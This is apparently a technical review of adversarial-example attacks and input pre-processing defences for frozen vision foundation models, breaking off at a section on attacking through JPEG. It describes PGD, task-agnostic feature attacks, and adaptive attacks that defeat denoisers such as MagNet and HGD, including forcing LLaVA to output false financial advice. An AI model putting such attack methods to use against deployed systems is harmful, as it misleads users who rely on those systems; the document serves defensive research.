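# Input pre-processing defences against adversarial examples for frozen foundation models

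## Adversarial examples and the user who cannot retrain the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned it to a different class.

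The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples and computes new ones at every step. Many people who use image models cannot do this. They build on a foundation model, a large network that one organisation trains on broad data and many others reuse, and they leave its weights unchanged, or "frozen". They can still change the input with a pre-processor, which is any function applied to an image before it reaches the model, such as JPEG compression, a blur, a denoising network, or an auto-encoder that compresses the image and rebuilds it. Researchers study how much protection a pre-processor gives and how much remains once the attacker knows about it.

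### The perturbation budget

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with another one, so researchers limit the size of the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) writes this limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, and ε (epsilon) is a small number. The model must also misclassify x′. Any wrong answer counts in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder.

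The distance is usually a norm of the difference between the two images. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l0 norm is the number of values changed. These norms are not interchangeable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 12 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). A guarantee against l2 changes of length 1 therefore covers only a small part of what the l-infinity budget allows.

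Budgets also vary between papers. The experiments below use 3/255, 8/255, 10/255 and 0.05 (nearly 13/255), and a result at one budget does not carry over to a larger one. Real attackers also don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but argue that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

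### Projected gradient descent

Training lowers a model's loss, the number that measures how wrong its answer is, by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as:

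x_next = Π [ x_now + α · sign(∇L) ]

Each entry of the gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original, the projection Π moves it back to a distance of ε, the maximum the budget allows.

A classifier with four pixel values is enough to see it work. Let its weights be w = (1, −2, 3, −2), and let it answer "cat" when the score w·x is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The image x = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.6 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer is "cat", which is correct. The loss rises as the score falls. The attacker therefore lowers the values with positive weights and raises the others, which gives the signs (−1, +1, −1, +1). Take a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.02:

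- After one step the image is (0.58, 0.62, 0.38, 0.22) and the score is 0.04, still "cat".
- Another step would give (0.56, 0.64, 0.36, 0.24), but each value would then lie 0.04 from where it started. The projection returns them to (0.57, 0.63, 0.37, 0.23). The score is −0.04, and the answer is "dog".

An attack within this budget can lower a linear classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.03 × 8 = 0.24. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a closed formula for a change that reverses the sign of the score. In this example, it moves each value by 0.05 and turns 0.2 into −0.2, though moving each value in the same direction by anything more than 0.025 is enough to flip the answer.

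Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why such small changes are enough. If an image has n values and the weights have an average size of m, the attacker can move the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its contributions to the score tend to cancel. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, while leaving the nearly black-and-white digits readable.

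Deep networks are not linear, so PGD takes many steps, often from a random starting point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. The conjecture depends on a usable gradient, but some pre-processors remove the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking.

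### What the downstream user controls

A system built on a frozen model computes

answer = head(backbone(pre-processor(x)))

The backbone turns the image into features, a list of numbers that describes its content. The head is a small final layer that the user trains on these features for their own task. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) surveys the models used as backbones. Two of them recur in the research on pre-processing. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, and CLIP was trained on images paired with text.

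A user who downloads DINOv2 can read all its weights and compute gradients through the whole network. They could retrain it in principle, but the largest version has about 1.1 billion parameters, and any change to the weights also changes the features that existing heads depend on. The user still controls the head and the pre-processor, and can train the pre-processor with gradients passed back through the frozen backbone. They can also use gradients to test their own system against white-box attacks before someone else attacks it.

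A customer of a paid service has less access to the model. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that companies offer pre-trained encoders commercially as well as releasing them. The customer sends an image and receives features or an answer. They can alter the image before sending it, and can train a head if the service returns features. Because the service returns no gradients, they have to train any pre-processor without the model or on a substitute for it.

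The backbone may also be part of a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. PaliGemma, for example, joins the image encoder SigLIP to the language model Gemma. Its weights are public, but fine-tuning only the encoder risks breaking the match between the encoder's features and the language model. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for defending such models at the input. A user of an off-the-shelf vision-language model has no separate head to train and can change only the image and the prompt.

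### One backbone, many tasks

A shared backbone is a single point of failure, because an attacker who can distort its features enough does not need to know what the head does with them. Zhou and colleagues showed this in 2023 with AdvEncoder, an attack that trains a generator network to produce one fixed perturbation. Adding this perturbation to almost any image drives the encoder's features away from those of the original. At a budget of 10/255, average success rates ranged from 61% to 88% across fourteen kinds of encoder pre-trained on the small images of CIFAR10, and from 67% to 83% for encoders pre-trained on ImageNet.

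Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compute a separate perturbation for each image. They record the features of the clean image, subtract the average feature vector of a set of training images, and run PGD to make the altered image's features point in as different a direction as possible. The attack uses neither a label nor a head. They compared it with attacks built for one task on the smallest DINOv2 model, holding the visible distortion equal:

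| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the features, no head | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The feature attack is nearly as effective as each specialised attack on the task that attack targets. But the specialised attacks also harm other tasks, and the one on classification ruins segmentation as well. The main advantage of the feature attack is therefore that the attacker does not need the task head.

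Other systems did as badly. CLIP, used without task-specific training, fell from 56% to 0.03% accuracy on a set of ImageNet-style photographs. PaliGemma's score on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, fell from 131.4 to 16.4, and the attackers did not need to run its language model. Scores on yes/no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76%, but guessing would get many of those right. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents another task-agnostic attack, designed for attention-based backbones.

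The approach also works on newer vision-language models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacked four of them through the vision encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. At a budget of 0.05, at least 93% of attacks changed the description of the image, as judged by a separate language model. Attacks that tried to force a chosen description succeeded only 2% to 41% of the time, depending on the model.

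Light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, did not protect DINOv2 from adversarial images made on the public version. Pulfer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10.4% on these images after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues report that AdvEncoder still worked well after full fine-tuning, but they used older convolutional encoders and a universal perturbation. The disagreement therefore remains open, though it does not affect users who cannot fine-tune at all.

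Pulfer and colleagues also found that ordinary edits barely affect DINOv2's classification accuracy, which was 95.8% after JPEG compression and 95.9% after a horizontal flip. They say that their own attack does not withstand transformations such as resizing and flipping. This is the simplest case for a pre-processor, in which the defender looks for an edit that the backbone tolerates and the perturbation does not survive.

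### The ladder of attackers

How well that works depends on which attacker the defender has in mind.

| Attacker | What they have | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Some access to the undefended model | Attack it as though there were no pre-processor |
| Transfer | A different model whose weights they can read | Attack that model and send the result to the real system |
| Queries only | The outputs of the deployed system | Try many images and follow the changes in the output |
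| White-box on the backbone alone | The backbone's weights, but not the pre-processor or head | Run PGD on the features |
| Adaptive | Full knowledge of the pipeline, including the pre-processor | Design an attack against all of it |

The order is only rough, and the categories overlap. An oblivious attacker ignores the defence but may still know the model well. Belousov and colleagues, for instance, give their oblivious attacker the full weights of both backbone and head. An attacker who can only query the model may know nothing about the pre-processor, but every query passes through it, so its effects are included in what they measure.

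Transferring a perturbation from one model to another is the least dependable route of attack. Pulfer and colleagues found that perturbations made on one backbone only sometimes damaged another, with no clear pattern. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) offers a partial explanation: different encoders emphasise different regions of the same image, so a perturbation may fall in a region that matters little to the other encoder. This unreliability offers little protection to a public backbone, since the attacker can download the same weights and does not need a substitute model.

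Carlini and colleagues say there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the designer assumes that the method is public and keeps secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key or freshly drawn random numbers. The decisive test is therefore an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the agreed limits.

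Robust accuracy, the share of altered inputs that a model still classifies correctly, can't be interpreted without knowing which of these attackers produced the inputs. It also depends on the attack used. Belousov and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of DINOv2 and tested it against two attacks, both with a budget of 3/255 and neither adapted to the compression. Accuracy was 94.6% on clean images and 52.7% under PGD, compared with zero under PGD for the undefended model. It fell to 2.75% under the Structure Invariant Attack, which averages gradients over randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies of the image so that the perturbation survives editing.

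Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Reporting only the strongest of several attacks can inflate the figure further. If two attacks fool the model on opposite halves of the test images, either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Athalye and colleagues recommend using the best attack for each image, which gives 0% in this example.

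## What adversarial fine-tuning of the backbone costs and buys

The direct alternative to a pre-processor is to change the backbone's weights so that small perturbations no longer move its features far. A developer can train the model from scratch on adversarial examples, or give an already trained model a short extra round of such training, known as adversarial fine-tuning.

### The objective and its cost

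Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, δ is the perturbation, y is the correct label and L is the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low on the perturbed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate the solution with a few steps of PGD. After each weight update, they compute new adversarial examples, because the old ones were computed for the previous weights.

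An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each PGD step adds another of each. With K attack steps, the total is K + 1 forward and backward passes, so ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training on the same number of images. This count is slightly high because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the usual compute overhead at five to ten times.

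The total compute depends mostly on how many images the developer uses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP's large image encoder with ten attack steps and two passes over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, which comes to some 28 million forward-backward passes. Training the original CLIP took 12.8 billion, so the fine-tuning added about 0.2%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a smaller run on InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model with a 20-billion-parameter language model. It used 9,000 training steps of 24 images, with two attack steps each, on a single machine with four H100 GPUs.

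Adversarial pre-training is a much larger undertaking than fine-tuning. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model called ΔCLIP on 5.12 billion small images with two attack steps each, then on 512 million larger images with three, and finally on 128 million still larger images with four. The attack steps roughly tripled the number of passes through the model, from 5.8 billion to 18 billion. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

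### TeCoA and FARE

CLIP can classify images without a trained classification head. It compares the image's features with the features of text prompts such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the prompt with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023), the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, trains the image encoder to match adversarially perturbed ImageNet photographs to the prompts for their correct classes.

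Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with TeCoA. It trains only against the names of ImageNet's classes, so it doesn't constrain the features of other concepts. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) get the same similarity, but a language model that takes the features as input receives numbers twice as large from the second.

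Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and trains the new encoder φ to lower this loss:

L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

The features of every attacked image z should thus stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean image x. Since z = x is allowed, a low loss also means the features of clean images have barely changed. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and any text prompt changes by at most 2/‖φ_orig(x)‖ times the distance the features have moved. If the original feature vector has a length of 10 and moves by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1.

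They compared the two methods on ImageNet and on 13 other datasets, using two strong attacks from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with fixed settings:

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, 4/255 (%) | Other 13, clean (%) | Other 13, 2/255 (%) | Other 13, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
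| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels were used to train it. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA when both are trained at the same perturbation budget. But the version of FARE trained at 4/255 loses 12 points of clean accuracy on those datasets, and an attack at that budget still succeeds on about two images in three.

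The effect also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, this version of FARE cut clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, while on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, accuracy rose slightly. The PCAM dataset inflates the robust averages. It has two classes, and original CLIP scores 52% on it, little better than guessing. FARE scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, probably because it gives nearly the same answer every time. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% at 4/255.

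Newer fine-tuning methods have improved on this only a little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present one called DAFT in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. DAFT adds a second term to a FARE-style loss. This term pulls the features of an attacked image towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. They trained DAFT and the methods they compared it with on the same captioned photographs, using two A100 GPUs for each model. Across eleven datasets, DAFT's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 23.0%, compared with 21.6% for FARE. Its clean accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.3% for FARE and 76.4% for the original CLIP.

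Smaller encoders seem to do worse. Fu's (2026) survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, reports results for a smaller CLIP encoder on nine datasets at a budget of only 1/255. FARE averaged about 47% on clean images and 18% under attack, while TeCoA averaged 34% and 21%. The undefended encoder averaged about 60% on clean images.

Pre-training on adversarial examples gives a much better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than fine-tuning on them. ΔCLIP scored 74.8% on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. On photographs of cars it scored 91.7% and 88.0%, whereas FARE scored 12.7% under the same attack. ΔCLIP is a larger model and takes larger images, so the training method doesn't account for all of the difference. On the satellite photographs, however, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was 5.0%, below FARE's.

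### How a clean head inherits robustness

A hardened encoder can protect a head trained without adversarial examples. A linear head multiplies the features by a weight vector w, so its score can change by at most ‖w‖ times the distance the features move. If ‖w‖ is 2 and attacks within the budget can move the features by at most 0.3, the score can change by at most 0.6. Those attacks cannot change the head's decision on any image it classifies correctly by a margin greater than 0.6. Adversarial training does not guarantee such a limit on feature movement, but the same reasoning explains why robustness carries over to tasks that the encoder's developer never considered.

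Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA, a vision-language model that joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. They replaced the encoder with the FARE version and changed nothing else. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the caption score (CIDEr) fell from 115.5 to 102.4 on clean images and rose from 3.1 to 40.9 on images attacked at 4/255. They also ran 10,000-step attacks to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, such as false financial advice. These succeeded every time against the original encoder and never against the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

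That protection depends on the perturbation budget. When Wang, Xie and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at 16/255, four times the budget used in training, it succeeded against LLaVA with FARE 65% of the time.

The swap also harms some abilities more than others. With FARE, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model hallucinates objects in images, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA. FARE therefore reduces the mismatch between encoder and language model but does not remove it.

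A developer who can retrain the language side is free to choose an encoder whose features differ from CLIP's. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared several encoders in LLaVA with the language side trained only on clean images. The attacked scores below are for their strongest untargeted attack, at 8/255:

| Image encoder | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
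|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-CLIP, adversarially pre-trained on web images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that keeping an encoder close to CLIP's original features, as FARE does, limits how robust it can become. That may be right, but AdvXL-CLIP also had far more adversarial training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Malik and colleagues also attribute the ImageNet-trained encoder's weak result to its lack of training on text, but that encoder is also smaller than the others.

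Two groups got useful gains from adversarial training only when they started from a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its scores under attack were zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the same approach produced a "completely crashed model". With a robust encoder in place, Malik and colleagues found that adversarially training the language side raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered it by 2.5 points on clean images.

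Adversarially training only the linear head works no better. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this on a traffic-sign classifier with a frozen encoder in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. AdvEncoder and a similar attack still succeeded more than half the time on average, because a linear layer can do little to repair features that the attack has distorted.

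### Gen-AF and ZePAD

Some cheaper schemes let the downstream user harden the encoder with their own data. Zhou, Li and colleagues proposed one called Gen-AF. It works in two stages:

- The user adversarially trains the encoder and the head together, with a very small learning rate for the encoder and a normal one for the head. An extra loss term keeps clean images in the same positions relative to one another in feature space, so that the encoder retains what it learned in pre-training.
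- The user then measures how much each layer contributes to robustness. They freeze the layers that matter most and train the others on clean images to recover some of the lost accuracy.

Before designing Gen-AF, its developers tested 19 image edits on the inputs to a small encoder. Even with the edits at their highest severity, the AdvEncoder attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against every edit. This is evidence against simple pre-processing, though a defender would not choose several of the edits, such as artificial fog and snow. The developers also left out diffusion models, which can clean an image more thoroughly, because training one would cost too much for their intended user.

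Gen-AF still reduces clean accuracy, and the user has to repeat it for each task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an example in which Gen-AF raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

Lei and colleagues try to avoid this loss with ZePAD, which uses three encoders. Two are public encoders, pre-trained by different methods, that the user adversarially fine-tunes once. The user trains the third on clean local data. Each encoder has its own head, and the system weights their predictions by confidence. The third encoder tends to be the most confident on clean images, and the other two on adversarial ones.

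With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, ZePAD's average clean accuracy on that dataset was 93.6%, compared with 93.3% for the baseline. On photographs of house numbers, it was 94.6%, compared with 66.4%. This larger gain probably comes more from the third encoder than from the defence. House numbers look little like CIFAR10's animals and vehicles, so an encoder trained on the user's own data would help even without an attack.

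ZePAD's threat model is also limited to adversarial examples that an attacker makes on a public encoder and transfers to the user's system. An adaptive attacker could look for an image that makes the clean encoder both wrong and confident, the case the confidence rule handles worst. ZePAD must also run every image through three encoders.

*Robustness Tokens* (2025) trains a few extra tokens for DINOv2 and leaves its original weights unchanged. These tokens are vectors that the encoder processes alongside the image patches. Training used only 1,600 ImageNet images. Unlike a pre-processor, this method requires the user to be able to insert the tokens into the encoder.

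### Downloading a robust encoder

The strongest alternative to a pre-processor is a hardened encoder that someone else has already trained. One well-funded organisation can train it once and publish the weights for every downstream user to build on. A FARE encoder has the same architecture as the original, so it adds no computation at inference, whereas a pre-processor adds some for every image. Publishing the weights doesn't undermine the results above, because the white-box tests already assume that the attacker has them.

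Schlarmann and colleagues released their FARE and TeCoA models, and Malik and colleagues describe the AdvXL encoders as publicly available. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extends FARE to DINO and DINOv2. In that work, adversarial fine-tuning even improved one kind of clean performance, as the hardened encoders agreed with people 3 to 7 percentage points more often about which of two images looked more like a third. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) uses FARE on the encoder of a world model, which predicts how an environment will change.

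A user starting a new project on CLIP should therefore try a robust checkpoint before building a pre-processor. A pre-processor is easier to justify when no robust checkpoint is available.

**The weights are closed.** Only the provider of a paid service can harden or replace its encoder.

Nobody has published a robust version of the 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2. The hardened encoder mentioned above is the smaller "base" size, so it is not a direct replacement. A user with open weights and a few GPUs could run FARE themselves, as the InternVL example shows, but they would still have to accept the loss of clean accuracy and test the result on their own task.

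**The rest of the model depends on the encoder.** Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one trained using FARE, without retraining anything else. Belousov and colleagues argue that PaliGemma's encoder can't be adversarially trained without retraining the whole model, but the LLaVA results show that this isn't a general rule. After the swap, however, LLaVA lost about 11% of its COCO caption score on clean images and a quarter of its accuracy on questions about text. An operator who can't accept losses of that size, or can't retrain the language side to recover them, has to leave the encoder as it is.

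## Early denoising auto-encoders and the attacks that defeated them

Researchers first put learned denoisers in front of unchanged classifiers in 2014. They usually used a denoising auto-encoder, which learns to rebuild a clean image from a corrupted one. Over the next four years, such denoisers scored well in their developers' tests but failed when attackers targeted the denoiser and the classifier together.

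### Gu and Rigazio's auto-encoder

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) attacked four small classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce a wrong answer, and fooled each classifier on more than 99% of test images. Blurring the images helped only partly. The heaviest blur they tried cut their convolutional network's error rate on adversarial images from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error rate on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

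They then trained an auto-encoder to turn adversarial images back into the originals and leave clean images unchanged. With the auto-encoder in front, the four classifiers misclassified only 2.2% to 2.7% of new adversarial images, not much more than their error rates on clean ones. An auto-encoder trained on adversarial images from one classifier also lowered the error rates of the other three, to between 2.2% and 9.2%. An auto-encoder trained to remove ordinary random noise, without any adversarial images, brought the error rates down to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

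In all these tests, the attack targeted the classifier alone. But an auto-encoder is also a neural network, so it and the classifier form one longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio did this, they found that the defended system was easier to attack than the classifier on its own, because adversarial examples needed smaller changes. The average distortion (the squared change per pixel) fell from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional network and by at least 41% for the other three.

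Gu and Rigazio suggest that this happened because the auto-encoder had learned to reproduce pixels without using any information about the classification task. They concluded that developers should train the whole system together, with a penalty on outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly. This requires retraining the classifier, and it raised the distortion needed to fool the convolutional network only slightly, from 0.095 to 0.106.

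### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained their auto-encoders only on clean images, so that the defence would not depend on any particular attack. They assumed that natural images lie close to a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and that adversarial examples mostly lie off it. An auto-encoder that has seen only natural images should reproduce those accurately and other images less accurately. MagNet uses this in two ways:

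- **Detectors** reject suspicious images. One kind measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖, where AE(x) is the auto-encoder's output, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. Another kind runs the classifier on both x and AE(x) and rejects the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.
- A **reformer** handles the images that pass. It replaces x with AE(x), and the classifier sees only the replacement.

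A large perturbation tends to produce a large reconstruction error, which a detector can catch, and the reformer can often undo a small perturbation. Meng and Chen used clean images to set each detector's threshold, so that it would reject at most 0.1% of the digits and at most 0.5% or 1% of the CIFAR10 photographs.

The MagNet paper tests the defence against ten attacks on the undefended classifier. One of them, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the l2 size of the change and reduces an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. With MagNet, accuracy under this attack was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR10. These figures count a rejected adversarial image as a correct answer, so they are not robust accuracy in the usual sense. On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on MNIST and by 3.8 points on CIFAR10, from 90.6% to 86.8%.

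Meng and Chen also reported that MagNet failed against an attacker who knew its weights. When they computed the attack through the reformer, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to almost zero. They argued that defending against such an attacker was too hard for the time being and proposed a "grey-box" attacker instead, who knows everything about the defence except its trained weights. Against this attacker, they trained eight different auto-encoders and had MagNet choose one at random. An attack built on one auto-encoder always or nearly always succeeded if MagNet chose the same one, but accuracy stayed above 90% if it chose any other. Average accuracy was about 81%, roughly what would be expected if the attacker had a one-in-eight chance of guessing the right auto-encoder.

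A better attack does not need to guess. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 auto-encoders of their own and searched for a single perturbation that would get past all of them. They minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier loss over all reformers) + d · (detector loss over all detectors)

The first loss falls as the reformed images move towards the attacker's chosen class. The second reaches zero when no detector rejects the image. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, so images that passed theirs would probably pass the real ones. They then tested the images on a MagNet built from 16 auto-encoders whose weights they had not used to make them. The attack produced the chosen wrong answer 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR10.

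MagNet forced the attacker to make larger changes, raising the average l2 distance from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR10. But a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so a distance of 0.45 corresponds to a typical change of about two grey levels per value, which is still very hard to see. An attacker with the defender's actual weights would probably need smaller changes.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence in which a generator network restores the image. They ran their standard attack through the generator and the classifier together, and it succeeded every time. The generator sometimes moved the adversarial images further from the originals, and the average distance rose from 4.3 to 5.8.

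### HGD and the growth of small errors

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) put a denoiser in front of a fixed Inception v3 classifier and tested it on full-sized ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than MNIST and CIFAR10 images. They found that an ordinary auto-encoder loses too much detail at this scale, so they used a U-net, which adds connections that carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder. Their U-net predicts only the perturbation, which the system subtracts from the image, so the network doesn't have to redraw the whole picture.

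They first trained both networks in the usual way, to minimise the pixel difference between the denoised image x̂ and the clean image x. The high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, uses the same U-net with a different loss:

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here f(x) is the output of a late layer of the frozen classifier, and the norm is the sum of the absolute differences. In the version below, f gives the logits, the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. The "direct" attacks used Inception v3 itself, alone or with two other classifiers, and did not account for the denoiser. The "transferred" attacks used Inception v4.

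| Denoiser | Clean (%) | Direct, 4/255 (%) | Direct, 16/255 (%) | Transferred, 4/255 (%) | Transferred, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Auto-encoder, pixel loss | 58.3 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 55.9 | 48.8 |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| U-net, logit loss (HGD) | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

Of the two pixel-trained networks, the U-net produced images much closer to the originals under the direct attack at 4/255, with an average error of 0.014 compared with 0.036 for the auto-encoder. Yet the classifier got only 20.0% of the U-net's images right, compared with 51.4% of the auto-encoder's.

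To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the difference between each layer's output and its output for the clean image, as a fraction of the size of the clean output. After pixel-level denoising, this error began small but grew from layer to layer, and at the top of the network it was almost as large as for an untreated adversarial image. If each of ten layers increased the error by half, an error of 1% at the input would become 58% at the output. A pixel loss penalises all small errors equally, including the few that the classifier will amplify.

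HGD's loss penalises those errors and doesn't constrain the pixels directly, so its output contains more pixel noise than the adversarial input image. Liao and colleagues conclude that the network partly removes the attacker's perturbation and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own.

HGD also took few resources to train and was reusable. Its developers built the training set by attacking 30,000 photographs in seven ways before training began. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 worked almost as well in front of a ResNet, raising its accuracy under the direct attacks at 16/255 from 38.4% to 71.7%. It also protected images from 250 classes absent from its training data. In a 2017 competition organised by Google Brain, an HGD system took first place among 107 teams, scoring 0.953 against 156 submitted attacks, while the runner-up scored 0.924. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks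 and Defences Competition* (2018), describes the winning method.

Liao and colleagues described their direct attacks as "white-box", but conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 75.2% that Liao and colleagues had reported, and attacks aimed at a chosen class succeeded every time.

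Athalye and Carlini write that Carlini and Wagner introduced the oblivious attacker only to show that some defences fail even against a very weak opponent.

### Attacking through JPEG with BPDA

A learned denoiser is differentiable, so PGD works on it directly. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient. Guo and colleagues had proposed five transformations as defences, and several of them share this property:

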